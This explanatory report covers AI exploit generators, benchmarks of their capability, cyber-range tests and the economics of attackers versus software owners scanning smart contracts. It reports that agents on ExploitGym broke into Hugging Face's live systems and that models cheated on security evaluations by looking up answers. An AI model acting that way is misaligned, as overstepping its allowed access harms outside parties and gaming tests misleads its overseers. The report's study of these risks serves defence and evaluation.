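# Dual use of AI exploit generators: attackers, defenders and software owners auditing their own code

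## What is an exploit generator, and how capable are the current ones?

An exploit generator is a system that automatically produces a tested demonstration of a software security flaw, or a working attack that uses it. It either finds the flaw itself or starts from one that someone has already described. Academic researchers built early versions in the 2010s. The current ones are large language models, the technology behind chatbots, running as agents. The model reads source code, runs programs, studies the results and tries again, for hours if necessary.

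Exploit generators are dual use. An attacker can use one against a stranger's server, and a company or volunteer maintainer can run the same tool on their own code before release and fix the flaws it finds. Who gains more depends partly on how good the tools are, and they have improved very quickly. In 2025 the best models could trigger about a fifth of the known flaws in a standard test. By the end of 2026 the strongest systems could turn nearly half of the flaws in a much harder test into full attacks, and could break into a well-protected simulated company network without human help.

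### From flaw to attack

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone do what the software should not allow. A proof of concept is a minimal input or procedure that triggers the flaw. An exploit is a working attack that uses the flaw to reach a goal such as theft or control of a machine. A patch is a code change that removes the flaw.

An old bug in PHP, the programming language behind a large share of websites, shows how a bug description, a proof of concept and an exploit differ. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) uses it to explain a test of how AI models respond to security requests. The bug, listed as CVE-2016-5399 in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, was in bzread(), a function for reading compressed files. The function handled errors badly, so PHP could write data outside the block of memory reserved for it. This description helps a programmer and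 harms nobody directly. A proof of concept makes PHP crash under a memory checker, which shows that the bug is real but gives its holder no further power. A published exploit opens a remote shell, which lets its user type commands on someone else's web server. PHP's developers patched the function long ago, so the attack fails on an up-to-date copy.

Public code repositories often use "proof of concept" and "exploit" inconsistently, as Saebo and colleagues point out, and this obscures most of the work of building an exploit. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) describes that work as a ladder. The attacker first gets the program to run the faulty line, then makes it misbehave, then turns the misbehaviour into a reliable way to read or change memory, and only then takes control of what the program does next. Software makers have spent decades making the later steps harder. Operating systems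 load code and data at random addresses so that an attacker cannot know in advance where anything is. Browsers run the code of web pages in a sandbox, a walled-off region that should keep a single error from exposing the rest of the machine. Some flaws reliably crash a program but never yield an exploit.

### Proof by running

Software owners have long had automatic scanners. A static scanner reads code without running it and flags patterns that resemble known mistakes. Each flag is a guess that somebody has to check, and many can turn out to be false alarms. *Beyond Detection* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 4,364 smart contracts, the blockchain programs that hold and move money, that tools had reported as vulnerable. Roughly 75% were unexploitable because the flaw either did not exist or posed no practical risk.

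An exploit generator tests its ideas about a flaw by running the program, which helps it reject plausible but mistaken ones. The agent writes an input based on what it thinks is wrong, feeds it to a copy of the program and reads the result. If nothing happens, it revises the input or the idea. Engineers can detect memory errors automatically by compiling the program with a sanitizer, which adds checks that halt the program and report an error at an illegal memory operation. To tie an input to a particular flaw, testers run it on the versions from before and after the patch. If only the old version crashes, the input has probably hit the flaw that the patch repaired. To check a full exploit, testers can hide a random secret where only someone with unauthorised control could read it, and count the attack as successful if the agent retrieves the secret.

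A working exploit is useful to both defenders and attackers, and nothing in the file shows which use it is for. Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) note in *ExploitGym* that software owners can use one to judge how severe a flaw is, decide what to patch first and check that a defence works. The same file spares an attacker the cost and expertise of developing an exploit, and it may be all the attacker wanted.

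A generator's failure to exploit a flaw proves much less than a success, because the flaw may be harmless or the model may have given up too soon. Wang and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro often stopped early after judging a flaw unexploitable. They solved 7 and 12 tasks respectively, while the best model solved 157 on the same set, so at least some of those judgements were probably wrong. Owners who conclude that their code is safe because a model found no exploit are relying on the quality of that model.

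### From fuzzing to the AI Cyber Challenge

Fuzzing, which dates from 1990 and so predates AI agents, tests a program by running it on huge numbers of random inputs and recording the crashes. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports that OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that has fuzzed open-source projects continuously since 2016, has found over 13,000 vulnerabilities in more than 1,000 projects. Fuzzing costs little to run, but it is slow to find deep bugs. *CyberGym* cites a median of 324 days for fuzzers to reveal a vulnerability in OSS-Fuzz projects. Fuzzers also don't determine whether anyone could exploit the crashes they find.

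Zhang and colleagues credit Avgerinos and colleagues (2011) with introducing and popularising automatic exploit generation. A typical technique was symbolic execution, which treats a program's input as an unknown. The analysis works out the conditions under which execution reaches the faulty line, adds the conditions for an attack to succeed, and uses a mathematical solver to compute an input that meets them all. This worked under narrow assumptions. Many early systems handled only one class of memory error, needed a fixed memory layout, or required the usual defences to be turned off.

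DARPA, the US military's research agency, then ran a contest called the Cyber Grand Challenge from 2014 to 2016. Autonomous systems competed to find, exploit and patch flaws, using techniques such as fuzzing and symbolic execution. *ATLANTIS* (2025), which describes the system that won DARPA's next contest, calls the Grand Challenge a proof of concept on a contrived computer architecture. The target programs were simplified, and no one used them outside the contest.

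The successor, the AI Cyber Challenge of 2023 to 2025, used real open-source software and allowed language models. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, describe it as the largest competition to date for autonomous systems of this kind. According to Trail of Bits (2025), the security firm that came second, teams earned points for finding vulnerabilities, proving they existed and patching them correctly, with credit for speed and accuracy and no human help during the run. Because the goal was defence, teams did not have to build full attacks. Seven of the 42 teams in the 2024 semifinal reached the final, and DARPA announced the results in August 2025. Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two Korean universities, won the first prize of $4 million.

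DARPA planted 70 flaws in the 54 million lines of code given to the finalists. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* lists 54 of them as found (77%) and 43 as patched (61%), with an average of 45 minutes to a patch. A later DARPA summary gives 86% and 68%, up from 37% and 25% at the semifinal. Both sets of percentages match the same 54 finds and 43 patches if DARPA later reduced the number of valid planted flaws to 63, though its summary does not say so. The systems also found 18 real flaws that DARPA had not planted. ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care* lists six of these in C code and twelve in Java, and counts 11 patches for real flaws. DARPA's slides list all 11 patches under Java, so flaws in C, the language most prone to memory errors, were evidently harder to repair.

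Each success cost about $152 in computing and model fees. DARPA compared this with bug bounties, the payments that software owners make to outsiders for reporting a flaw, which range from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. The comparison somewhat understates the cost of the automated systems, because the $152 leaves out the two years that each team of engineers spent building its system.

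### Reproducing known flaws: CyberGym

The finalists had built elaborate software around their language models. In most of the tests researchers now use to track progress, a model has an ordinary coding environment and little else, so the results better indicate what a person without a specialist team could do.

CyberGym, from the University of California, Berkeley, contains 1,507 past vulnerabilities from 188 open-source projects, almost all of them memory errors in C and C++ code. In the standard setting, an agent receives the unpatched source code and a short description of the flaw, including its rough location and cause. It must produce an input that crashes the old version but not the patched one. This tests only proofs of concept, not the later stages of exploit development. Reproducing a known flaw from a public report still takes human experts about five hours.

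In the first results, from 2025, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 17.9% of the tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5 later reached 22.0% with extended reasoning. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which the company did not release to the public, scored 83.1%. Tech Jacks Solutions, which compiled the published scores, warns that the gap is not exact because the 2025 figures come from a sample of 300 tasks and the Mythos figure from the full set. The gap is still too large for any plausible correction to remove. By November 2026 GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, had reached 85.3%.

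That last figure comes from an audit by Ding and Wu (2026), *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*. They compared the description, patch and program versions for every task and found inconsistencies in 338 of them, or 22.4%. They also found that 89 of GLM-5.3's successful inputs had not triggered the intended flaw. In one task, on the text-rendering library HarfBuzz, the intended flaw was in the code for one kind of font table, but the model's input crashed a different part of the font reader. It passed because the newer version also fixed that bug. Counting only hits on the intended flaw lowers the score to 78.8%. An unintended crash is still a real bug that the software's owner needs to fix, so the lower score is a better measure of the model's precision than of its danger. Scores can also be too low, because in 205 tasks the patched version still contains a flaw that fits the description,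 and a correct answer can therefore crash both versions and fail.

Scores on CyberGym are now too high to separate the strongest models. During the original work, agents also found 34 previously unknown vulnerabilities, some by accident while working on another bug. A successor, *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), has 920 tasks in which an agent must find the flaw, prove it and write the patch, which is closer to what a software owner needs from a tool.

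### Building full attacks: ExploitGym and ExploitBench

Anthropic later said that when it announced Mythos Preview, no public benchmark was hard enough to measure the model's ability to build exploits. Two public benchmarks for this were released in May 2026.

ExploitGym tests the step after the one CyberGym tests. The agent receives an input that already triggers a known flaw and must develop it into an attack that runs unauthorised code and retrieves a hidden secret. The 898 tasks cover 520 flaws in ordinary programs, 185 in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome, and 193 in the kernel of the Linux operating system. A second AI agent reads the record of each successful run to check that the attack used the intended flaw. With two hours per task and the standard defences off, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks (17%) and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 120 (13%). Only one other model succeeded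 on more than 15 tasks.

When Wang and colleagues reran the successful tasks with the defences on, Mythos Preview still succeeded on 45 of its 157 and GPT-5.5 on 21 of its 120. The defences, built up over decades, stopped most of the attacks, so an owner who ships software with them off gives up a good deal of protection. The original counts of 157 and 120 also understate what the models could do to a real target. They exclude 69 runs by Mythos Preview and 90 by GPT-5.5 in which the agent retrieved the secret through some other flaw, which a real attacker would be free to do. With those runs included, the totals are 226 and 210.

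ExploitBench is smaller and stricter. It contains 41 known flaws, all in V8, with every normal defence switched on, and it awards credit for 16 separate steps, from reaching the faulty code to running code of the attacker's choice. Google offers $10,000 to the first person who submits a working exploit for a flaw of this kind. Lee and Brumley found that publicly available models reached the faulty code on nearly every flaw and often caused a crash, but only GPT-5.5 completed the last step, on a single flaw and with its maker's own coding tool. Mythos Preview, which is not publicly available, completed it on 18 of the 41.

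In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra surpassed the spring results, scoring 100% on ExploitBench, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI suspected that the model's training data might have included some of the benchmark's older flaws, so it built a second version from 20 serious V8 flaws made public between June and August. Astra scored 39.0% on that version, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Memorization may explain part of the drop, but the newer flaws may also be harder, and the two scores are not enough to tell which. During the newer test, the model also found and exploited two previously unknown flaws in V8, which memorization does not explain.

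The same model scored 42.4% on ExploitGym. In November OpenAI announced GPT-6 Cyber, a version specialised for security work and open only to approved customers. It scored 48.5%, against 32.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 48.5% on ExploitGym* (2026). If OpenAI kept to the two-hour limit, that is nearly triple the 17% that Mythos Preview scored six months earlier, in May. Other developers' models have scored much lower. When the US standards agency NIST ran ExploitBench on Kimi K3, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, the model achieved full code execution on none of the 41 flaws. The most capable models in NIST's comparison averaged 20.

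Several things about these tests push the numbers up or down, and they do not all push the same way:

- All the flaws are known, and the agent receives a head start: a triggering input in ExploitGym, and the patch itself in ExploitBench. Neither test measures the search for new flaws, which is most of what an owner wants before release.
- Every task contains a real flaw, so a model loses nothing by raising false alarms. An owner's time goes largely on those.
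- ExploitGym leaves out Windows, iOS and Android, and counts only attacks that run code. A theft of data by other means would score zero.
- Nobody has a complete set of solutions. Some of the 898 flaws may be impossible to exploit, in which case the highest achievable score lies below 100% by an unknown amount.
- The main results come from models with their safety filters off. When Wang and colleagues switched OpenAI's default filters back on, GPT-5.5 made no progress towards an exploit on any task.

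Models also cheat. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) audited runs by 22 models on another set of security tasks and found that excluding passes obtained by cheating, for instance by looking up published answers, lowered the average pass rate from 41.5% to 26.1%. In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on ExploitGym went further and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The break-in was worthless as a test result, but it is hard to dismiss as evidence of capability against a real company.

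### Breaking into whole networks

An exploit for one program is rarely enough for an attacker, because a real intrusion takes many steps, such as getting onto one machine, stealing a password and moving to the next. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests how well models can carry out a whole attack on their own, from first access to final goal, using cyber ranges, which are simulated networks of computers and services built by experts.

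One of these ranges, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a small company with about 20 machines. It would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. A later version finished it in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3, and solved Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system, in 3 of 10, according to the news report *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

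Critics could fairly object that The Last Ones was weakly defended and that its builders had planted a route through it. The institute's next design answered both points. Zero Energy took five months to build, with help from the security firm SpecterOps and a design review by the National Cyber Security Centre, the UK's cyber defence agency. It follows many recommended defensive practices and has no planted route. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced on 1 December that both of those OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the details:

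| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its ranges before. Henry de Zoete, its chief executive, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

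The conditions were easier for the models than those at a real company. The models again ran without their safeguards, no security team was watching, and a mistake in the setup gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out. The missing security team is probably the largest difference. An intruder who needs 15 hours on a monitored network could set off an alarm at any point in that time, and defenders who notice can cut off a machine or change the passwords.

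Tests give mixed evidence of how well exploit generation carries over to real products. OpenAI's experts saw GPT-6 Astra find unknown flaws in a hardened browser and chain them into an attack that ran commands on the host computer. On that evidence, the company rated the model "Critical", the top level of its risk scale for cyber capability. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), an outside evaluation, agreed that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws across a range of targets, but reported no successful attack on a fully hardened one. The two teams may have meant different things by "hardened". Irregular also tested evasion, the skill of avoiding detection, and found that the model barely improved on GPT-5.6 Sol, scoring 52% against 51%.

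## If attackers and defenders run the same tool, who earns more from it?

A thief earns more than an outsider who reports flaws for a reward, because the thief keeps everything the attack brings in and the reward is typically about a tenth of that. Project owners gain by avoiding a loss, and they can check the code before it holds any money. If a scan were the only cost, owners would need less at stake than thieves to make it worthwhile. But false alarms, repairs and the chance that nobody would have attacked raise the amount owners need at stake, often above what thieves need. As a result, the tool pays for both owners and thieves on large targets, but only for thieves on many small ones.

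### Why researchers use smart contracts

The value of a flaw in ordinary software is largely guesswork because it depends on how many people use the program, what an attacker could do to them and how much the repair costs. Xiao, Killian and colleagues, who studied the economics of AI attacks in a 2025 project with Anthropic, chose smart contracts because a flaw there can be priced directly. A smart contract's transactions are public, and it pays out automatically, without human approval, so a successful attack is worth the money it removes. In November 2025, an attacker used a rounding error in Balancer, an application for trading cryptocurrencies, to take more than $120 million.

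Researchers can measure how much such thefts would earn by running the attack on a copy of the blockchain as it stood on a given date.

Smart contracts are unusually easy to rob because of the same features that make them easy to price. Responding to this research in *AIs Exploiting Smart Contracts*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2025) repeats his long-held argument that a human process is a security feature. A bank can question a strange payment and sometimes reverse it, while a theft from a smart contract is usually instant and final. Xiao and colleagues note that attacks on contracts and on other software need similar skills, such as following a program's logic and checking its limits, so the skills probably carry over to other software better than the dollar figures do.

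### A1: reproducing real thefts

*AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation* (Gervais and Zhou, 2025) presents A1, an exploit generator that works with any general language model. A1 gives the model six tools, which let it fetch a contract's code, read its state and try an attack on a copy of the blockchain. Each run allows up to five attempts. A1 reports only attacks that leave the attacker with more money.

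Gervais and Zhou tested A1 on 36 real thefts from April 2021 to April 2025. They ran six models twice on each theft, which took 432 runs and $335 in model fees. At least one model succeeded on 26 of the 36. Of the 27 cases from VERITE, an existing benchmark, A1 solved 17 (63%) and the fuzzer ItyFuzz solved 10.

The simulated takings came to $9.33 million, of which a single case, Uranium, supplied $8.59 million. Four of the 17 solved benchmark cases yielded practically nothing. Some of the older thefts may also have been in the models' training data, but A1 succeeded on five that took place after the training cutoff of OpenAI's o3, so o3 could not have memorized them.

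OpenAI's o3-pro, the strongest model, succeeded in 54% of its runs at an average of $3.59 each, or about $6.60 per success. Google's Gemini Flash succeeded in only 15% but cost 3 cents a run, or about 20 cents per success. Flash solved 8 of the 36 cases and o3-pro solved 23, so a thief who is content with easy targets could do well with Flash. An owner has to protect a particular contract, even if it is a hard target, which is a reason to pay for the better model.

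### How much does a late start cost?

Gervais and Zhou also estimated how quickly a defender has to act after a flawed contract goes live. For 19 of the thefts, they could work out when the flaw first became exploitable. Half of these flaws had been exploitable for more than 24 days before the real attack. They then randomly paired A1's running times with these periods, 100,000 times for each model, and counted how often A1 would have finished before the attack.

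The paper's abstract gives a success probability of 86–89% for an immediate start and 6–21% after a week's delay. These ranges are not comparable. The first is the probability that A1 stops running before the historical attack, whether or not it has produced a working exploit. The second also requires a working exploit, which the weaker models rarely produced even with unlimited time.

On the stricter measure, o3-pro's result falls from 46.5% with an immediate start to 21.0% after seven days. On timing alone, the same figures imply a fall from 86% to about 39%. A defender who starts a week late therefore loses slightly more than half of the opportunities, a much smaller loss than the abstract suggests.

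A related claim by Gervais and Zhou about delay also needs correcting. They modelled the profit from running A1 continuously on new contracts, with revenue capped at $20,000 per exploit. They write that o3-pro would be profitable even if only 0.1% of contracts had a flaw and each scan started 30 days late, but a figure caption gives the required rate as 0.6%. The caption fits their other numbers better, because at a flaw rate of 0.1% and a delay of only seven days, a scan would earn at most $4.20 on average but cost about $6 in their model.

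### The thief and the bounty hunter

Those estimates assume that only the defender has A1. Gervais and Zhou also consider what happens when both sides have it and race to scan every new contract. Their model uses four quantities:

- V is the money an attacker could take from a flawed contract.
- r is the share of contracts with such a flaw, set at 0.1%.
- c is the cost of one scan, set at $3.
- b is the share of V that a defender receives as a bounty, set at 10%.

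Both sides are equally good, so each finds a flaw first half the time. The thief's expected profit per scan is rV/2 − c, which is zero when V = 2c/r, or $6,000. On average, the thief spends $3,000 scanning 1,000 contracts to find one with a flaw, and the defender gets to half of those flaws first, so each successful theft costs $6,000 in scans.

The defender is paid a tenth as much for the same work. Its expected profit is rbV/2 − c, so it breaks even when the contract holds 2c/(br), or $60,000. On a contract that holds $20,000, the attacker makes a profit on average, while the defender makes a loss.

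The difference grows as each side reinvests. A theft of $100,000 pays for about 33,000 more scans, while the $10,000 bounty for the same flaw pays for about 3,300. Gervais and Zhou conclude that widespread use of such tools could favour attackers unless bounties approach the full value at risk or defenders' costs fall tenfold.

The $3 figure is probably a little low. Gervais and Zhou call it the 95th percentile of o3-pro's costs, yet they report an average of $3.59 for the same model. At $3.59, the break-even values would be $7,180 and $71,800. The ratio between them would still be ten, because it depends only on the size of the bounty. A 50% bounty would cut it to two.

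The tenfold difference in rewards would exist without AI, but AI lowers the cost of examining a contract. At $3 a scan, a thief can afford to examine almost every contract. If a human expert charged $3,000 instead, the same formula would put the thief's break-even at $6 million, and most contracts would be too small to be worth examining. *When Verified Source Becomes Attack Input* (2026) describes the older situation similarly, with owners often paying for more expert attention to a contract than an attacker could justify.

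The model leaves out the risk of arrest, the cost of laundering the money and competition from other thieves, all of which would make theft less attractive. If ten equally fast scanners competed for each flaw, each would win a tenth of the time, and a thief's break-even would rise to $30,000. The owner would still lose the same amount whichever thief arrived first.

### The owner's break-even

The "defender" in this calculation is an outsider. Gervais and Zhou mention defenders who protect a contract by pausing it, but their payoff formula includes only the bounty. Owners who find a flaw in their own code receive no bounty, so their gain is the loss that the scan prevents, which can be the whole of V.

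The same model can also cover an owner who scans before release. Gervais and Zhou do not report this extension, which uses round numbers for illustration.

Before release, the owner is not racing an attacker, because the contract holds no money yet. If every flaw would otherwise lead to a theft, a scan saves the owner rV on average and costs c. The scan breaks even when V is c/r, or $3,000, which is half the thief's break-even value.

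But scanning has other costs. Suppose that one scan in ten raises a false alarm, which takes $200 of an engineer's time to dismiss, and that a real flaw costs $2,000 to repair. The average scan then costs $25, made up of $3 in model fees, $20 for false alarms and $2 for repairs, since only one contract in 1,000 needs a repair. This raises the break-even value to $25,000.

Attackers would have missed some of the flaws even without the scan. If they would have found only half of the flaws, the scan prevents half as much loss for the same $25, and the break-even value doubles to $50,000.

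| Who scans | What the calculation includes | Break-even value |
|---|---|---|
| Thief | Scan cost, even race | $6,000 |
| Bounty hunter | Scan cost, even race, 10% bounty | $60,000 |
| Owner before release | Scan cost only | $3,000 |
| Owner before release | Scan cost, false alarms, repair | $25,000 |
| Owner before release | The same, but attackers find only half of the flaws | $50,000 |

Under the last set of assumptions, a thief can profit from scanning contracts worth between $6,000 and $50,000, but their owners can't. Many real thefts are this size. *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collected 541 real incidents and found a median theft of about $49,000. A few enormous thefts raised the mean to $2.1 million.

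For a large contract the decision is easy. With $1 million at stake, the same scan prevents an average loss of $500 for $25.

The result for smaller contracts depends heavily on false alarms, which account for $20 of the $25. *When Verified Source Becomes Attack Input* treats them as the main asymmetry between attackers and defenders, because a defender has to check every finding by hand while an attacker needs only one profitable flaw. An exploit generator's own tests reduce this checking. If they cut false alarms from one scan in ten to one in a hundred, the owner's break-even would fall from $50,000 to $14,000.

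Cheaper models would help the thief more than the owner. If the cost of a scan fell from $3 to 30 cents, the thief's break-even would fall from $6,000 to $600. The owner's would fall only from $50,000 to $44,600, because the engineer's time would cost as much as before. Owners gain more from a tool that wastes less of their engineers' time than from a cheaper one.

The 0.1% flaw rate is probably too low for new code. Gervais and Zhou use it for contracts that are already live, which owners have often had checked. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) describes a benchmark of 117 serious flaws from 40 audits, mostly public competitions to find flaws, or about three per audit. The cases were selected for the benchmark, so this average is a poor guide to typical code, but it suggests that serious flaws are much more common before an audit than the 0.1% rate implies. At a flaw rate of 1%, the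 owner's break-even would be $8,600 instead of $50,000, even with the original number of false alarms.

### When users bear the loss

The analysis so far assumes that the owner bears the whole loss. In practice, much of the money in a smart contract belongs to its users, so the owner may lose only some fees, their reputation or a small deposit of their own.

If the owner bears 10% of the loss, every break-even value for the owner rises tenfold, so the $50,000 in the last row of the table becomes $500,000. The owner's incentive is then similar to that of the bounty hunter, who also receives a tenth of the amount at stake. An anonymous developer who can walk away after a theft may bear none of the loss, in which case the scan isn't worth paying for to the developer, however much of users' money is at risk.

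The scan is just as valuable to users as before. Together they would gain from any scan that costs less than the loss it prevents, but each has only a small part of the total at risk, so a user who paid for a scan would mostly be protecting other people's money. An owner can therefore reasonably decide, on financial grounds alone, not to run a $3 scan that would save users far more.

### SCONE-bench: a scan of live contracts

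Xiao and colleagues tested how much such a scan could earn. Their benchmark, SCONE-bench, contains 405 smart contracts that attackers robbed between 2020 and 2025. With eight attempts each per contract, ten models together produced working exploits for 207 of the contracts (51%) and took $550 million in simulated funds.

A separate test used only contracts robbed after the models' training cutoffs, to rule out memorization. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together exploited 19 of these, or 56%, for $4.6 million. Two of the contracts accounted for 92% of the money. The value of an exploit depended mainly on how much money the contract held, and hardly at all on the length or complexity of its code.

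These totals are revenue, not profit, because someone had already picked out the contracts with flaws. To measure profit, Xiao and colleagues needed contracts with no known flaws. They started with the 9.4 million contracts published on the Binance Smart Chain blockchain between April and October 2025, and kept the 2,849 tokens that had recent trades, public source code, and at least $1,000 available for trading.

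In simulation, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 each found two new flaws with a combined value of $3,694. GPT-5 did this for $3,476 in fees, or $1.22 per contract. Its exploits averaged $1,847 in revenue and $1,738 in cost, for a net profit of $109 each.

The results are close to the assumptions in A1's model. Two flaws in 2,849 contracts is a rate of 0.07%, so at $1.22 per contract, each flaw cost $1,738 to find. The $109 profit also depends on having no competition. If a rival had reached either flaw first, the other would not have covered the fees.

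Rivals reached both contracts. The developers of the first didn't answer messages, and while Xiao and colleagues were arranging a rescue, an anonymous outsider with good intentions recovered the funds and returned them to their owners. There was no way to contact the developer of the second, and four days after the AI agent found the flaw, an attacker used it to take about $1,000. A self-audit before release could have caught that flaw.

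A profit of $218 on an outlay of $3,476 would tempt few criminals, but it is a conservative estimate of what they could earn. Most of the fees went on contracts where the agent found nothing, and a thief could use simple signs to skip many of them. The first flaw was worth about $2,500 in October but would have been worth nearly $19,000 in June, when more money was available. The models were also becoming more efficient, with the amount of text they had to process for a successful exploit falling by 70% across four generations of Claude.

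Later models took far more. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, updated SCONE-bench with 12 thefts reported after 1 January 2026. Claude Mythos Preview exploited all 12 and took $35 million in simulated funds, about $15 million more than the next model. Among Anthropic's models since Opus 4.5, simulated revenue doubled every 0.7 months. This trend is fragile because it is based on 12 contracts and a few models, and one or two rich contracts can dominate the total. It also can't continue on this set, because Mythos Preview has already exploited every contract in it.

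Anthropic released SCONE-bench publicly, arguing that attackers had enough reason to build such tools themselves and that owners could use it to test their contracts before releasing them.

### Are the models better at stealing than at protecting?

A1's model assumes that the tool is equally useful to both sides. But a thief needs to find and exploit only one flaw, while an owner needs to find them all and fix them without breaking the contract. If AI models are better at the thief's job, the break-even values understate the thief's advantage.

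The first results from EVMbench seemed to show this. OpenAI built the benchmark with the cryptocurrency investment firm Paradigm to test detection, exploitation and repair separately. At its release in February 2026, the best model exploited 72% of the flaws it was given, while the best scores for detection and repair were 45.6% and 41.5%, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities*. OpenAI's page now lists 71.0% for exploitation by GPT-5.3-Codex, compared with 33.3% for GPT-5, which came out about six months earlier.

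OpenAI attributes the difference partly to how clear the goal is. An agent told to steal money can keep trying until the money is gone, while one told to audit a contract sometimes stops after finding one problem. One problem would be enough for a thief, but stopping there leaves the owner exposed to the rest.

The percentages are not directly comparable, though, because the exploit tasks used only a selected part of the benchmark. The audit firm OpenZeppelin (2026) also found that at least four of the flaws the benchmark marked as serious were not real. One depended on a number wrapping round when it fell below zero, which the contract's programming language prevents automatically. OpenZeppelin also pointed out that most of the audits were public before the models' training ended, so the models could have been trained on the answers. The firm has a commercial interest, because it sells human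 audits and is developing its own AI tools, but it gives technical reasons for rejecting each of the four flaws that other experts can check.

Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, tested the memorization problem with 22 real thefts that took place after every model in their study was released. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, identified the flaw in 13 of the 20 cases they could grade (65%). Five models then had six hours per case to exploit all 22, but none of the 110 attempts made a profit. The agents spent most of their time reading code and blockchain data, gave up after repeated failures, or could not put the necessary steps together.

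This result reverses the apparent advantage of attackers, but it is hard to reconcile with SCONE-bench, where Claude Opus 4.5 exploited 13 of 20 contracts robbed after its training cutoff. Opus 4.5 is older than both Claude models that failed in the test by Peng and colleagues. The set-up probably explains much of the difference. SCONE-bench gave agents a million units of the blockchain's currency at the start and counted the best of eight attempts. In Peng and colleagues' test, agents had to obtain the tokens for the attack themselves. A real thief would also have to obtain them, often by borrowing, but could try more than once.

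Huang and colleagues' CyberChainBench, from June 2026, compares the separate tasks better because all its cases are real incidents. It tests detection without hints. For exploitation, it identifies the flawed function and the type of flaw, then scores the share of the real attacker's profit that the agent obtains. For repair, it also supplies the original attack, and a patch passes only if it stops that attack and leaves past legitimate transactions working.

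| Test | Best detection score | Best exploit score | Best repair score |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVMbench at release | 45.6% | 72% | 41.5% |
| Peng and colleagues, EVMbench tasks | 47.5% | 61.1% | not tested |
| Peng and colleagues, 22 new thefts | 65.0% | 0% | not tested |
| CyberChainBench | 37.5% | 43.7% | 23.4% |

In CyberChainBench, GPT-5.5 had the best exploit score and took $57.4 million in simulated funds across 200 cases, at an average cost of $2.39. Repair attempts by the same model cost an average of $2.31 but succeeded less than a quarter of the time. Some of the failed patches stopped the attack by making the contract unusable. Gemini 3.1 Pro blocked 98.9% of the attacks, but only 1.1% of its patches also let legitimate users keep using the contract as before.

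There is therefore fairly good evidence that models are better at exploiting a known flaw than at repairing it. It is less clear that they are better at an attacker's whole job, which includes finding the flaw without hints. None of the detection scores counts false alarms, which may be the owner's largest cost.

A clean scan can miss a substantial share of flaws, judging by the scores. In the tests by Peng and colleagues, all or nearly all of the models found six of the 22 new flaws, mostly simple mistakes within a single function, but every model missed another four. Peng and colleagues recommend a scan before release to check for well-known mistakes, with human auditors for the rest. If a scanner misses half of the flaws, the break-even values roughly double, to $12,000 for the thief and $96,000 for the owner under the assumptions least favourable to the owner.

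For most smart contracts, an owner who waits until after release to audit the code also loses the chance to repair it. Of the 541 contracts that Huang and colleagues studied, only 153 let the owner replace the code later. The other 388 could not be changed once they were on the blockchain, so their flaws were permanent.

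## What can a project owner do that an attacker cannot, and the reverse?

A project owner can search the code before anyone else uses it, fix the flaws they find, and stop an attack that needs several flaws by fixing just one of them. An attacker may need only one flaw that the owner missed, doesn't have to fix anything, and can keep using a known flaw against people who run old versions. The owner's best opportunity is therefore before release, when no old versions exist. After release, the risk to users depends largely on whether the attacker's tool misses the same flaws as the owner's, and on how quickly users install fixes.

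### The owner's advantages

A project owner has a head start on attackers because it can search the code before release, as often as the schedule allows, and any flaw it fixes then never puts users at risk. A policy brief from Harvard's Belfer Center describes attackers and defenders as racing to find randomly distributed flaws, and says the defenders of a very complex system are unlikely to find every flaw first. But it adds that developers can check for common errors before they make a system available.

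Owners also know more about the code. The maker of a closed-source program has the source code, while outsiders usually work from the compiled version, which is harder to read. Open-source projects don't have this advantage, and companies can lose it. Murphy and Stone (2025) note in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* that the hacking group Midnight Blizzard has gained access to commercially sensitive source code. Knowledge of the design is probably harder to steal. The people who built a program know which inputs it should trust and which odd behaviour is intentional, so they can judge many suspected flaws faster than outsiders can.

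Only the owner can change the official version of the program, either to remove a flaw or to redesign the program so that similar flaws cannot occur. An outsider who finds a flaw can report it, publish it or exploit it.

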